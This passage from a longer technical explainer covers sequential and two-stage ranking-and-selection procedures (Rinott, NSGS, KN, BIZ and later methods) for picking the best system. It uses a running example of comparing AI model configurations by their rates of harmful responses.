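| 10 | about 3.70 | about 220 |
| 20 | 3.385 | 184 |
| 50 | about 3.24 | about 168 |
| Very large n0 | 3.16 | 160 |

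The last row is the limit in which the variance estimates are perfect. Even then, Rinott's procedure would require 160 trials instead of Bechhofer's 150, because it uses Slepian's inequality, which does not account for the correlation between the comparisons.

The penalty becomes severe with very few first-stage trials. In the forum user's case of two systems and a 99% target, h is 10.276 at n0 = 3 and approaches 3.29 as n0 grows, so the sample size is almost ten times as large with three first-stage trials as with many. With four systems and a 90% target, Wilcox's table gives 2.912 at n0 = 10, while Goldsman uses 2.720 at n0 = 20, so the larger first stage reduces the total by about 13%.

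Raising n0 beyond 20 or 30 trials brings smaller gains. In Chen and Kelton's simulation, raising n0 from 20 to 30 reduced the average total from 5,412 to 5,120. A large first stage can also waste trials, because every system has to complete it. At n0 = 50, the formula requires 27 trials for a configuration with S = 8, so the tester would have run 23 too many. A reasonable n0 is therefore large enough to keep h low but smaller than the total the least variable system is likely to need.

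### Screening before the second stage

Rinott's second stage is often much larger than the first, and the tester runs it even for systems that have no realistic chance of being the best. *Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (Nelson, Swann, Goldsman and Song, 2001) proposed a procedure, known as NSGS after their initials, that uses the first-stage data to screen out weak systems and runs the second stage only on the rest. The screen resembles Gupta's subset rule but allows for unknown and unequal variances.

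The tester divides the error probability in two and allows α/2 for the screen and α/2 for the final selection. After n0 trials of each system, the tester calculates for every pair of systems

Wᵢⱼ = t √( (Sᵢ² + Sⱼ²)/n0 ),

where t is a quantile of Student's t distribution with n0 − 1 degrees of freedom. A t variable exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − α/2)^(1/(k−1)). System i survives if its first-stage mean is no more than Wᵢⱼ − δ below the mean of every other system j (or no more than zero below, if Wᵢⱼ is smaller than δ). If one system survives, the tester picks it. Otherwise, each survivor gets the second stage of Rinott's procedure, with h calculated for α/2 and for the original number of systems k.

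Subtracting δ makes the screen stricter than Gupta's, which is valid because the guarantee covers cases in which the best system leads by at least δ. For such a system to fall more than Wᵢⱼ − δ behind a rival, random error in the rival's favor must exceed Wᵢⱼ. There is no convenient exact distribution for comparing two means with different unknown variances, which is known as the Behrens–Fisher problem. Kim and Nelson explain that NSGS handles this with an inequality by Saibal Banerjee (1961), which shows that a t quantile with n0 − 1 degrees of freedom is always large enough.

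In the running example, t is about 2.75 and W is 17.4 points when both standard deviations are 20, so the screen drops a configuration whose average is more than 12.4 points below another's. With true means of 40, 35, 30, 20 and 20, it drops D in about nine experiments out of ten, and E equally often. The stricter α/2 raises h to about 3.817 and the total for each survivor from 184 trials to 234. Whether screening pays depends on how many configurations it removes:

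| Survivors | Total trials with NSGS |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 956 |
| 3 | 742 |
| 2 | 528 |
| 1 | 100 |

Rinott's procedure without a screen takes 920 trials, so the screen has to drop at least two of the five configurations to save any trials. Screening is more likely to help when there are many systems. Kim and Nelson point out that large sets of alternatives usually come from trying all combinations of some design variables, so their means tend to be spread out and few are close to the best.

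The proof must account for both stages using the same first-stage scores. Ni, Ciocan and colleagues, in *High Performance Ranking and Selection*, do this for a related procedure by imagining that the tester completes Rinott's second stage for every system, including the dropped ones. The best system fails to have the highest average in this imagined experiment with probability at most α/2, and the screen drops it with probability at most α/2. If neither happens, the best system survives the screen and has the highest average among the survivors. The chance of a wrong pick is therefore at most α, even if the two errors are related.

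The error probability need not be split equally or into only two parts. Kim and Nelson call the general technique "α-spending" and note that a procedure can spread the error probability over many stages. But each comparison of the means needs its own share. Nelson warns against repeating a 95% screen with more and more trials until one system is left, because each repetition adds to the chance of dropping the best system.

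### What the second stage ignores

Suppose that after 20 trials A averages 41 and D averages 19. Rinott's procedure without a screen still gives D another 164 trials. In Nelson's example, design 3 took 769 runs and finished with the lowest average, 8,356. Nelson calls the procedure inefficient because it uses only the variances from the first stage to decide how many more trials to run.

Stein's argument would fail if the second-stage sample sizes depended on the first-stage means. Suppose the tester gave fewer second-stage trials to configurations with low first-stage averages. If the best configuration had an unlucky start, it would get few more trials, so its early bad luck would weigh heavily in its overall average. Given the sample size, that average would no longer be normal and centered on the true mean, as the first step of the proof requires. Procedures that base sample sizes on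 estimated gaps between the means therefore need a different justification.

Ignoring the means has a practical advantage. Each system's sample size depends only on its own first-stage scores, so a tester with five machines can assign one configuration to each and compare the results once, at the end. NSGS loses a little of this independence because its screen compares all the systems' first-stage means. After the screen, it ignores the means, as Rinott's procedure does. If C survives with a first-stage average 10 points below A's, it still gets its full 214 additional trials.

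## Kim and Nelson's sequential elimination

Fourteen years before Rinott, Paulson (1964) published a procedure that stops sampling systems once they are clearly behind, in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*. The procedure takes one observation at a time from each remaining system and requires all systems to have the same variance. Kim and Nelson (2001) removed this restriction in *A fully sequential procedure for indifference-zone selection in simulation*, and their procedure is known as KN. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) call KN the major milestone in bringing sequential selection to computer simulation.

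### Paulson's shrinking allowance

In each round, the tester takes one observation from every surviving system and updates the sample means. After r rounds, a system survives if its mean is no more than

a/r − λ

below the highest mean. Once this expression turns negative, the allowance is zero. The constants a and λ are positive, and λ must be smaller than the margin δ. In their 2003 tutorial, Kim and Nelson describe the rule as a combination of two older ideas. Each round applies a screen like Gupta's subset rule, with an allowance that shrinks as data accumulate. If several systems last until the allowance runs out, the highest sample mean wins, as in Bechhofer's procedure.

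Suppose the tester is comparing five configurations with δ = 5 points and α = 0.05, knows that σ is 20, and sets λ to δ/4, or 1.25 points. Hong and Nelson (2005), in *The tradeoff between sampling and switching*, report that Paulson recommended δ/4. These values make the constant a equal to 467. The allowance is 45 points after 10 rounds, 22 after 20 and 3.4 after 100. It reaches zero in round 374, so the experiment must end by then.

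### Splitting the error among the rivals

The procedure can run up to 374 rounds with several comparisons in each, so a rival could eliminate A by chance at many points. The proof first reduces the problem to pairs. The tester picks wrongly only if some rival eliminates A, and comparisons among the rivals can't do that, so the proof only has to consider the k − 1 pairs that include A.

By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. So if each rival's chance of eliminating A is at most α/(k − 1), or 1.25% in the example, the chance that any of them eliminates A is at most α. The sum usually overstates the real risk, so the procedure takes somewhat more observations than it needs.

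B eliminates A if the running sum of the differences B − A rises above a − λr in some round r. Adding λ to every difference makes the threshold constant, so B eliminates A if the running sum of B − A + λ rises above a. A leads by at least δ, so each term averages at most λ − δ, which is −3.75 points in the example. The sum therefore tends to fall, and it can rise above a only if chance favors B over a long run of results.

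For normal terms with mean −m and variance v, the probability that the running sum ever exceeds a is at most exp(−2ma/v). Here m is at least δ − λ and v is 2σ², which gives

P(B eliminates A) ≤ exp( −(δ − λ)a/σ² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α/(k − 1) and solving for a gives

a = ln( (k − 1)/α ) × σ²/(δ − λ),

or 467 in the example. The bound covers every round at once, so the tester can check the means as often as desired without a further correction.

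Hong and colleagues derive the same procedure from hypothesis tests, one for each ordered pair of systems. They relate each test to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test has two parallel stopping boundaries, so sampling has no fixed maximum. Paulson's boundaries slope toward each other, and sampling must end by the point where they meet.

### A random path in a triangle

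KN uses a bound from the theory of Brownian motion that is tighter than Paulson's. Brownian motion with drift is a continuous random path. Its change over a period of length t is normally distributed, with mean and variance both proportional to t, and its changes over separate periods are independent.

The running sum of A's scores minus B's has the same properties, and with normal data it has exactly the distribution of such a path observed only at whole numbers of rounds. In the example, the sum rises by an average of 5 points per round, and each difference has variance 400 + 400 = 800. After 20 rounds, the sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of 126, so A may easily be behind. After 97 rounds, it averages 485 with a standard deviation of 279. The average grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

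On a chart of the running sum against rounds, the allowance forms a triangle lying on its side. The upper edge starts at a and falls by λ per round, while the lower edge starts at −a and rises by λ per round, so they meet after a/λ rounds. The tester drops B if the path leaves through the upper edge and wrongly drops A if it leaves through the lower edge.

Fabian (1974), in *Note on Anderson's Sequential Procedures with Triangular Boundary*, gave simple expressions for the probability of leaving such a triangle on the correct side and noted that they could improve Paulson's bounds. The most convenient case is λ = δ/2. If the path drifts upward by δ per round and V is the variance of one difference, then

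P(the path leaves through the lower edge) = ½ exp( −aδ/V ).

Paulson's bound with the same λ is exp(−aδ/V), exactly twice as large. The factor of one half comes from a symmetry. If the lower edge of the triangle is extended indefinitely to the right, the probability that the path ever crosses it is exp(−aδ/V). When λ = δ/2, the paths that cross have had enough bad luck to cancel the drift on average, so up to the crossing they behave as if they had no drift. A path without drift is equally likely to leave the triangle at the top or at the bottom, so half of these paths leave at the bottom and cause an error. The other half leave at the top first, and the tester has already dropped B by the time they cross the extended line.

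With σ known and λ = 2.5, Fabian's result reduces a from 701 to 590 in the running example. This shortens the triangle by 16% in both directions, with the same error probability.

The tester sees the path only at the end of each round, so the path could leave the triangle and return unnoticed. Kim and Nelson rely on a result by Christopher Jennison, Iain Johnstone and Bruce Turnbull, who proved that checking at separate times instead of continuously does not raise the error probability. Intuitively, the drift pulls the path up, so a path that leaves through the bottom is more likely to return before the next check than one that leaves through the top.

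### The KN procedure

KN replaces the known variance with an estimate from a first stage, as Rinott's procedure does. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose δ, α and a first-stage sample size n0 of at least 2. Calculate η = ½[ (2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n0 − 1)) − 1 ] and h² = 2η(n0 − 1).
2. Take n0 observations from every system. For each pair of systems i and j, subtract j's first observation from i's first, j's second from i's second, and so on. Calculate the sample variance Sᵢⱼ² of these n0 differences, and set r = n0.
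3. For each pair of surviving systems, calculate the allowance Wᵢⱼ(r) = max{ 0, (δ/2r)(h²Sᵢⱼ²/δ² − r) }. Drop system i if its sample mean is more than Wᵢⱼ(r) below that of any surviving system j.
4. If one system is left, pick it. Otherwise, take one more observation from each survivor, increase r by one and return to step 3.

Multiplying W(r) by r gives h²S²/(2δ) − (δ/2)r, which is the upper edge of a triangle with a = h²S²/(2δ) and λ = δ/2. A noisy pair has a larger sample variance S², which makes the triangle larger. The factor h² also makes it larger when the user demands a smaller error probability or has a poor estimate of the variance. A smaller margin δ makes the triangle taller and its edges close more slowly.

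The formula for η follows from Fabian's result. Given S², the chance that a rival exactly δ behind eliminates the best system is at most

½ exp( −aδ/V ) = ½ exp( −η(n0 − 1)S²/V ).

As in Rinott's proof, S² is independent of the sample means, and averaging over the chi-square distribution of (n0 − 1)S²/V turns the bound into ½(1 + 2η)^(−(n0 − 1)/2). Setting this equal to α/(k − 1) and solving for η gives the formula in step 1. Unlike Rinott's procedure, KN therefore needs no table or numerical integration.

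As in Stein's method, the variance estimate must come from the first stage alone. A larger first stage lowers h². For five systems and α = 0.05, h² is 11.4 with n0 = 10, 9.0 with n0 = 20 and 8.0 with n0 = 50. With perfect variance estimates, h² would be 7.4.

Sampling must end because every allowance falls to zero. Once r exceeds h²S²/δ² for a pair, the tester drops the system with the lower mean, and exact ties have probability zero for normal data. Goldsman and colleagues make this limit explicit by rounding h²S²/δ² down to a whole number N for each pair. The tester stops no later than one round after the largest N and picks the survivor with the highest mean, so the maximum length of the experiment is known once the first stage ends. If n0 already exceeds the largest N, the tester takes no more samples.

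### The running example

With n0 = 20, h² is about 9.02. Suppose the sample variance of the differences equals its true value, 800, for every pair. The triangle then closes at 9.02 × 800/25, or just over 288 rounds, so sampling ends after at most 289 observations per configuration.

To see when each rival would leave, suppose also that every sample mean equals its true mean. The running sums then follow their average paths, and a rival leaves as soon as the allowance drops below its distance from A:

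| Observations per configuration | Allowance W (points) | Configurations dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6 | None |
| 33 | 19.4 | D and E, 20 points behind |
| 58 | 9.9 | C, 10 points behind |
| 97 | 4.9 | B, 5 points behind |
| 200 | 1.1 | |
| 289 | 0 | |

At the end, A and B have 97 trials each, C has 58, and D and E have 33 each. The total is 318, compared with 750 for Bechhofer's procedure with known σ and 920 for Rinott's. This is the total for the average path, not the expected total. In a real experiment, B might be eliminated after 50 trials or after 200.

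Published simulations suggest the approximation is good. Hong (2006), in *Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Selection Procedures with Variance-Dependent Sampling*, ran KN on ten systems with means spaced δ apart, standard deviations of 10δ and n0 = 10. The average-path calculation gives about 4,540 total observations, and KN used an average of 4,366 over 1,000 experiments.

KN also does well in the slippage configuration, the case that determines Bechhofer's sample size. Hong and Nelson tested the procedures on ten systems, with the best ahead of all the others by exactly δ. KN took 977 observations on average and Rinott's procedure took 1,845. Bechhofer's procedure would need 1,170 even with the variance known. When the means were evenly spaced, δ apart, KN's average fell to 427, while Rinott's stayed at 1,845.

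The advantage grows with the number of systems. Kim (2003), in *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, applied the same method to a related problem, in which the user wants the best system only if it beats a known benchmark. With 100 systems of unequal variance in the slippage configuration, a two-stage procedure needed about 775,000 observations and the sequential procedure needed about 187,000. When the means were spread out, the two-stage procedure needed about 773,000 and the sequential procedure about 5,700.

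Kim also gives a more general formula for η, with a whole number c that sets the slope of the edges to δ/(2c). KN uses c = 1. A larger c makes the triangle lower but longer, so the procedure removes weak systems sooner but takes longer to decide between similar ones. With c = 2, the average-path total in the running example falls from 318 to about 284, but the maximum rises from 289 observations per configuration to 450.

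### Giving every system the same tasks

KN estimates the variance of paired differences, so the observations in a pair need not be independent of each other. Simulation researchers make use of this with common random numbers. They feed the same random inputs, such as the same sequence of customer arrivals, to every simulated design. A busy day then raises the waiting times of all designs together, and much of the noise cancels in the differences:

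Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

A tester of AI models can do something similar by giving every configuration the same task in each round. If some tasks tend to produce harmful responses from all the configurations, the configurations' scores will be positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences in the running example drops from 800 to 400. The triangle then closes at 145 observations instead of 289, and the average-path total falls from 318 to 167.

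KN's guarantee holds under this dependence because the Bonferroni inequality doesn't require independent events. A slightly smaller constant is valid if the systems are independent, so pairing gives up a small saving in observations, but Kim reports that a correlation above 0.02 is enough to make up for it. In an experiment with five systems and a simulated benchmark, Kim's sequential procedure took 991 observations with independent systems, 764 with a correlation of 0.25 and 268 with a correlation of 0.75.

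### Five inventory policies

Kim and Nelson compared KN with NSGS, the two-stage procedure with screening, on a small inventory model. Each policy has two numbers, s and S. When stock falls below s, the manager orders enough to bring it up to S. The goal was to find the policy with the lowest expected monthly cost over the first 30 months. They set δ = $1,000, n0 = 10 and a 95% target. The true costs in this model are known, so they could check the result.

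| Policy (s, S) | True monthly cost | Observations with NSGS | Observations with KN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20, 40) | $114,176 | 209 | 98 |
| 2 (20, 80) | $112,742 | 349 | 98 |
| 3 (40, 60) | $130,550 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 (40, 100) | $130,699 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 (60, 100) | $147,382 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 588 | 232 |

Both procedures correctly picked policy 2. NSGS dropped policies 3, 4 and 5 after the first stage, but KN kept policy 3 for six more rounds because its first screen has to be lenient enough to allow for all the later ones. KN made up for this extra sampling when comparing policies 1 and 2, which NSGS could decide between only after a large second stage for both.

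These totals come from a single run of each procedure. Hong and Nelson repeated the test 1,000 times with each. KN averaged 236 observations and picked policy 2 in 99.8% of the experiments, so its run in the table was typical. Rinott's procedure averaged 1,033 observations.

Policy 2 costs $1,434 a month less than policy 1, so the example lies in the preference zone. Kim and Nelson note that a user who did not know the true costs could conclude only that policy 2 is either the best or within $1,000 of the best. That conclusion again relies on a PGS guarantee.

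### When the means are close

KN saves observations when the running sums leave their triangles early. If the means are nearly equal, the sums have little drift and may stay inside the triangles for a long time. In the worst case for the running example, all five configurations last until the triangle closes, which would take 5 × 289 = 1,445 trials, compared with 750 for Bechhofer's procedure and 920 for Rinott's.

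Hong's later simulations suggest that KN usually stops well before its maximum number of observations even when the two leading systems differ by δ or less, although Hong and Nelson expect it to take nearly the maximum in that case. In a test with two systems exactly δ apart and known variances, the triangle closed at 921 observations per system, but sampling stopped after 295 on average. Even if two means are equal, noise usually carries the sum out of the triangle well before the end. In the running example, two equal configurations would need about 160 trials each on average before one was eliminated. Five nearly equal configurations can still need more than 750 trials in total, and the tester cannot know beforehand whether the means are that close.

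### Sampling noisy systems more often

KN takes the same number of observations from both systems in a contest, even if one is much noisier than the other. If one system has no variance, KN keeps sampling it even though the first observation already revealed its mean.

Hong's procedure allows unequal numbers of observations from each system. If the tester has m observations of system 1 and n of system 2, the difference between their sample means has variance σ₁²/m + σ₂²/n. Let t be the reciprocal of this variance. Hong proved that t times the difference in sample means behaves like Brownian motion at time t, with drift μ₁ − μ₂. The triangle method therefore still works, with t in place of the number of rounds.

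Each observation increases t, and the tester wants t to grow as fast as possible. For a fixed total m + n, t is largest when the numbers of observations are proportional to the standard deviations. (Rinott's procedure makes them proportional to the variances.) Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 10 and the tester can take 22 observations. Taking 11 from each system gives t = 0.109, while taking 2 from the less variable system and 20 from the other gives t = 0.182. The second plan gets about two-thirds further toward a decision with the same number of observations.

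In practice, the tester estimates the standard deviations in a first stage, then always samples the surviving system with the fewest observations relative to its estimated standard deviation. With two systems whose standard deviations were 1 and 10, this rule took about 39% fewer observations than KN. With ten systems whose standard deviations ranged from 1 to 10, it took 9% to 15% fewer. Hong obtained these savings with a smaller constant than the one with a proven guarantee. The smaller constant's validity is a conjecture supported by simulations.

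The savings are smallest when the noisiest systems are also the worst. The sampling rule then assigns many observations to systems that will soon be eliminated. Sample means can't be used to correct this, because the proof requires the sampling rule not to depend on them.

Hong's procedure also gives up the benefit of common random numbers. Hong compared it with KN on a job shop, a small factory whose owner is choosing between the current layout and seven ways of adding machines. KN needed 602 observations on average with independent simulations and 568 with common random numbers, while Hong's procedure needed 469. Common random numbers helped little here because the variance of the original layout was more than 3,000 times that of the best one, so almost all the noise in the difference between them came from the original layout. When variances are similar and the systems respond alike to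 the same inputs, KN with common random numbers may be the better choice.

### The cost of switching between systems

After the first stage, KN switches systems for almost every observation. On a single computer, each switch may involve saving the state of one simulation, loading another program and restoring that program's earlier state. In tests of AI models, changing the prompt takes almost no time, but loading a different fine-tuned model into memory may take longer than running a trial.

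Hong and Nelson compared KN with Rinott's procedure on ten systems with equal variances and means spaced δ apart. KN averaged 427 observations and 337 switches, while Rinott's procedure took 1,845 observations but only 20 switches, two per system. KN therefore takes less total effort only if a switch takes less effort than about 4.5 observations.

They also proposed two procedures that switch less often. The minimum switching sequential procedure (MSS) gives the apparent leader all the observations it could ever need, then samples its challengers one after another until each contest is decided. The multi-stage sequential procedure with tradeoff (MST) works in batches, and it uses the data so far and the cost of a switch to choose the size of the next batch. The table gives the average total cost of each procedure, with one observation as the unit of cost:

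| Cost of one switch | Rinott | KN | MSS | MST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,865 | 763 | 1,000 | 478 |
| 10 | 2,045 | 3,792 | 1,167 | 693 |
| 100 | 3,845 | 34,084 | 2,835 | 2,575 |
| 1,000 | 21,845 | 337,000 | 19,510 | 19,327 |

MST used the least computation at every switching cost. When a switch took as much computation as 1,000 observations, all three alternatives to KN used about the same amount, because nearly all of it went to the 20 or so switches that each requires.

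A simpler remedy is to run KN with several observations per round. The result by Jennison, Johnstone and Turnbull also covers less frequent checks, so the guarantee still holds. Suppose the tester in the running example runs ten trials of each surviving configuration between checks. On the average path, KN eliminates D and E after 40 trials each, C after 60 and B after 100. The total rises from 318 trials to 340, but the number of switches after the first stage falls from 218 to 24.

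Assigning each system to its own computer removes the switching altogether. But Kim and Nelson point out that the machines then have to exchange results after every observation, which loses much of the benefit of working in parallel. Larger rounds help with this too, because the machines communicate only once per round.

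## Why the procedures oversample, and how later ones save observations

A tester who asks for a PCS of 95% usually gets more. KN picked the best of the five inventory policies in 99.8% of Hong and Nelson's runs, although its target was 95%. The extra reliability requires more observations. In Bechhofer's procedure, raising the target from 95% to 99% takes 64% more trials. The excess tends to grow with the number of systems. Frazier (2014) writes in *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection* that few people consider the existing procedures practical for more than a few hundred systems.

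### Where the extra observations come from

The largest cause of oversampling is planning for the slippage configuration. Suppose a tester runs KN on the running example and knows that σ is 20. B, which is 5 points behind A, eliminates A with probability at most 1.25%. For C, 10 points behind, the bound is below 0.002%, and for D and E it is smaller still. PCS is therefore at least 98.7%, because the bounds for C, D and E use up almost none of their shares of the 5% error allowance.

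The margin has a similar effect when the true lead is larger than δ. If A led a rival by 10 points, KN with δ = 5 would drop that rival after 48 rounds on the average path. With δ = 10 it would need only 20 rounds, but the tester does not know the lead beforehand. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015), in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, call this source of waste fundamental to the indifference-zone formulation, since the guarantee must cover the worst case. Bayesian procedures avoid it by pursuing a different goal, which Frazier (2014) describes in *Decision-theoretic Methods in Simulation Optimization* as good average performance instead of a worst-case bound.

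A second cause is the Bonferroni split, which adds up the rivals' chances of eliminating the best system, A, as if no two of these events could happen together. But one bad run by A may put it behind several rivals at once, and the sum counts that single error several times. In KN, the sum also includes rivals that would have eliminated A later but were eliminated first.

Using a Bonferroni constant instead of the exact one in Bechhofer's procedure requires 7% more trials with five systems and 16% more with 100, where the sample size rises from 297 to 346 trials per system.

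The third cause is that the formula assumes a continuous path, while KN checks only after each round. Some wrong exits from KN's triangle go unnoticed between rounds, so the real chance of error is smaller than the formula allows. A standard correction models this by treating each edge of the triangle as 0.58 standard deviations of one paired difference further out. In the running example, this adds about 16 points to 590, or 3%.

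Finally, because KN estimates the variances only once, its triangle is 22% larger with n0 = 20 than it would be with known variances, and 55% larger with n0 = 10.

Wang and Kim (2013), in *Reducing the Conservativeness of Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures*, measured experimentally how many observations three sources of waste add to sequential procedures. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier report that, in these experiments, the difference between worst and typical cases tends to add the most, followed by the Bonferroni inequality and then the gap between continuous and discrete time.

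Wang and Kim also proposed procedures that update their estimates of the means, and in some versions the variances, as sampling continues. The procedures meaningfully reduced the number of observations in their experiments, but the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it holds as the number of observations grows without bound. In a real experiment, PCS can fall somewhat short of the target.

### Frazier's Bayes-inspired procedure

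Since the worst case has to stay, Frazier's procedure removes the Bonferroni split. It is called BIZ, for Bayes-inspired indifference zone. Instead of comparing systems in pairs, it gives every surviving system a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. When all variances equal a known σ², the number for system i is

qᵢ = exp(δYᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(δYⱼ/σ²),

where Yᵢ is the sum of system i's scores so far and the sum in the denominator runs over all survivors.

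To see what qᵢ means, imagine that the true means form the slippage configuration and that each system is equally likely to be the leader. Then qᵢ is the probability, given the data, that system i is the leader. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Set P = 1 − α and c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(k−1)), which is 0.0127 in the running example.
2. Take one observation from every surviving system and calculate the qs.
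3. If the highest q is at least P, pick that system and stop.
4. Otherwise, if the lowest q is c or less, drop that system, divide P by 1 − q, and recalculate the qs of the survivors. Repeat until every q is above c, then return to step 2.

The division in step 4 accounts for the risk that the dropped system was the leader. If that system had probability q of being the leader, the leader is still in the contest with probability 1 − q. Increasing P to P/(1 − q) compensates for this, because multiplying the two gives P again. The chance that the leader survives every drop and then wins is therefore at least 1 − α. The limit c ensures that P never exceeds 1, even after k − 1 drops.

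This argument gives the average PCS over the k possible leaders. The procedure treats all systems alike, so PCS is the same whichever system leads. If the tester could watch the qs continuously, the highest q would be exactly P when sampling stopped, and PCS in the slippage configuration would be exactly 1 − α. Because sampling happens in separate rounds, the highest q overshoots P slightly. Frazier describes BIZ as the first sequential elimination procedure with such a tight bound for more than two systems.

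On the average path of the running example, with σ known, BIZ drops D and E after 16 trials each, C after 34 and B after 68. It uses 202 trials in total, compared with 260 for KN with σ known. Frazier tested BIZ on problems with up to 16,384 systems, and it took significantly fewer observations than KN, especially on the largest problems.

Frazier's proof for separate rounds requires normal data and known variances that are equal or follow a pattern of whole-number multiples. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier prove an asymptotic version for other known variances and for non-normal data. When the variances are unknown, BIZ estimates them, updates the estimates during sampling, and samples each system in proportion to its estimated variance. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier conjecture that the asymptotic guarantee also holds in this case, and they support this with simulations.

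### Leaving a sphere instead of a triangle

Dieker and Kim (2021), in *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion*, also look at all the systems together, but they use a different stopping shape. The running sums of k systems are the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. Subtracting their average from each leaves only the differences between systems. The point starts at the origin and moves with every round, and the tester drops the system with the lowest sum once the point's distance from the origin,

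√( Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)² ),

reaches a set radius. The tester then checks the remaining systems against a new radius, without taking more observations, and continues sampling only if no further system has to go.

Dieker and Kim chose a sphere because every exit point on it is equally far from the origin. In the slippage configuration, the average path reaches BIZ's boundary at the boundary's closest point to the origin, but a path that strays in another direction has further to go and may take more observations.

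The best system can be dropped first, second, or at any later step, but only once. Unlike the errors in the Bonferroni sum, these errors never overlap, so their probabilities add up to exactly the probability of dropping the best system. For the first drop, Dieker and Kim use the known distribution of the point where a Brownian path with drift leaves a sphere, if it starts at the center. They calculate the sphere's radius from this distribution, with an approximation for large k.

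After the first drop, the path no longer starts at the center, so the formula does not apply. Discarding the old observations would make it apply again but waste data, so Dieker and Kim kept them and adjusted the radius by simulation. They simulated the procedure a million times with 1,000 systems, recorded at which drop the best system was lost, and enlarged the radius for drops at which this happened too often. They found that the same adjustment worked for other numbers of systems. Because the adjustment is based on simulation, the procedure is heuristic, and they leave a proof for the later drops as an open problem.

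They compared it with KN and BIZ on 2 to 8,192 systems, with a 90% target and 10,000 runs for each case. In every case, the new procedure's PCS was above the target or close to it. The savings depended on the variances and on the spacing of the means:

| Case | Result for the sphere procedure |
|---|---|
| Known, equal variances, many systems | KN took more than three times as many observations; BIZ took about as many |
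| Slippage configuration, unknown and unequal variances, 8,192 systems | KN took more than four times as many when the best system had the lowest variance, and six times as many when it had the highest |
| Slippage configuration, unknown and unequal variances | Up to 30% fewer observations than BIZ |
| Evenly spaced means, noisiest systems worst | Up to 63% fewer observations than BIZ |
| Evenly spaced means, noisiest systems best | Slightly more observations than BIZ |

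When variances were known and equal, BIZ did about as well as the sphere procedure, so most of the saving over KN in that case seems to come from avoiding the Bonferroni split, not from the sphere. The shape of the boundary matters more in the harder cases. Dieker and Kim acknowledge that both procedures are heuristic when variances are unknown.

### One test instead of k − 1

Wang, Wan and Chen (2023), in *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection*, remove the split. KN-type procedures control the error in k − 1 separate tests, one for each rival. Wang and colleagues instead set up a single problem with k hypotheses, each stating that a particular system leads all the others by at least δ. If the best system does lead by at least δ, exactly one hypothesis is true. The tester drops a system by rejecting its hypothesis, so the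 best system can be lost only by rejecting the true hypothesis, and the full 5% error allowance can go to that one error.

For each system, the procedure calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit the claim that this system is the best with how well they fit the alternatives. It drops the system when the ratio falls below α.

The tester can check this ratio after every round without correcting for the repeated checks, which makes the test "always valid". If a hypothesis is true, the inverse of its ratio corresponds to a test martingale, which behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the true hypothesis's ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1/20.

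Wang and colleagues prove the PCS guarantee for normal data, with known or unknown variances, and report that their procedure outperforms existing ones in simulations. The margin is optional, but supplying one lets the procedure stop sooner. Without a margin, hypothesis A is only that A has the highest mean, and the guarantee still holds as long as there is a single best system.

Unlike KN, this procedure can end with no system left, because it may reject all k hypotheses. Wang and colleagues suggest picking the system with the highest sample mean if this happens. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the 5% error probability already includes every case in which the procedure rejects the true hypothesis.

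### Relaxing the margin in checks against a limit

The methods so far leave the biggest source of waste in place, a margin that is small compared with the true gaps. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (Zhou, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce this waste in a related problem, where the tester wants to know which systems have a mean at or below a fixed limit. A tolerance serves as δ. If the limit is 50 and the tolerance is 5, the procedure has to classify systems correctly when their means are 45 or less, or 55 or more. Either answer is acceptable for means between 45 and 55.

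The usual check follows the running sum of scores minus the limit until it leaves a triangle like KN's. A tolerance of 10 would give a much smaller triangle, but the check could then misclassify a system at 56. Zhou and colleagues solve this by running two checks with the wider tolerance and moving their limits in opposite directions:

- The first check uses a limit of 45, so it is reliable for systems at 55 or above.
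- The second check uses a limit of 55, so it is reliable for systems at 45 or below.

The tester accepts an answer only if both checks agree. A system at 56 may pass the second check by mistake, but the first check will probably reject it. If the checks disagree, the tester keeps sampling until the ordinary check, with a limit of 50 and a tolerance of 5, gives an answer.

The user can choose several relaxed tolerances, or let the procedure estimate a suitable one for each system from the distance between its sample mean and the limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that both versions keep the original guarantee. A poor estimate may waste observations, but the two checks still have to agree. An earlier procedure also adjusted its tolerances automatically, but they note that it could fail to meet its guarantee when a mean was very close to the limit.

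In their experiments, both versions needed significantly fewer observations than the usual check when the distance between the means and the limit was much larger than the tolerance, but the savings disappeared when the means were close to the limit.

### Putting the estimated gap in place of δ

A more direct way to relax the margin is to replace δ in Rinott's sample-size formula with the estimated gap to the apparent leader whenever that gap is larger. Suppose the first-stage means in the running example equal the true means, and every sample standard deviation is 20. A and B still need 184 trials each, but C now needs 46, and D and E need none beyond their first 20. The total falls from 920 trials to 454.

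Chen and Kelton use a more cautious version that measures the gap from a confidence limit for the leader's mean instead of its sample mean. In the example, the lower 95% limit for A is 32.3. C is within δ of that limit, D and E need 31 trials each, and the total is 614.

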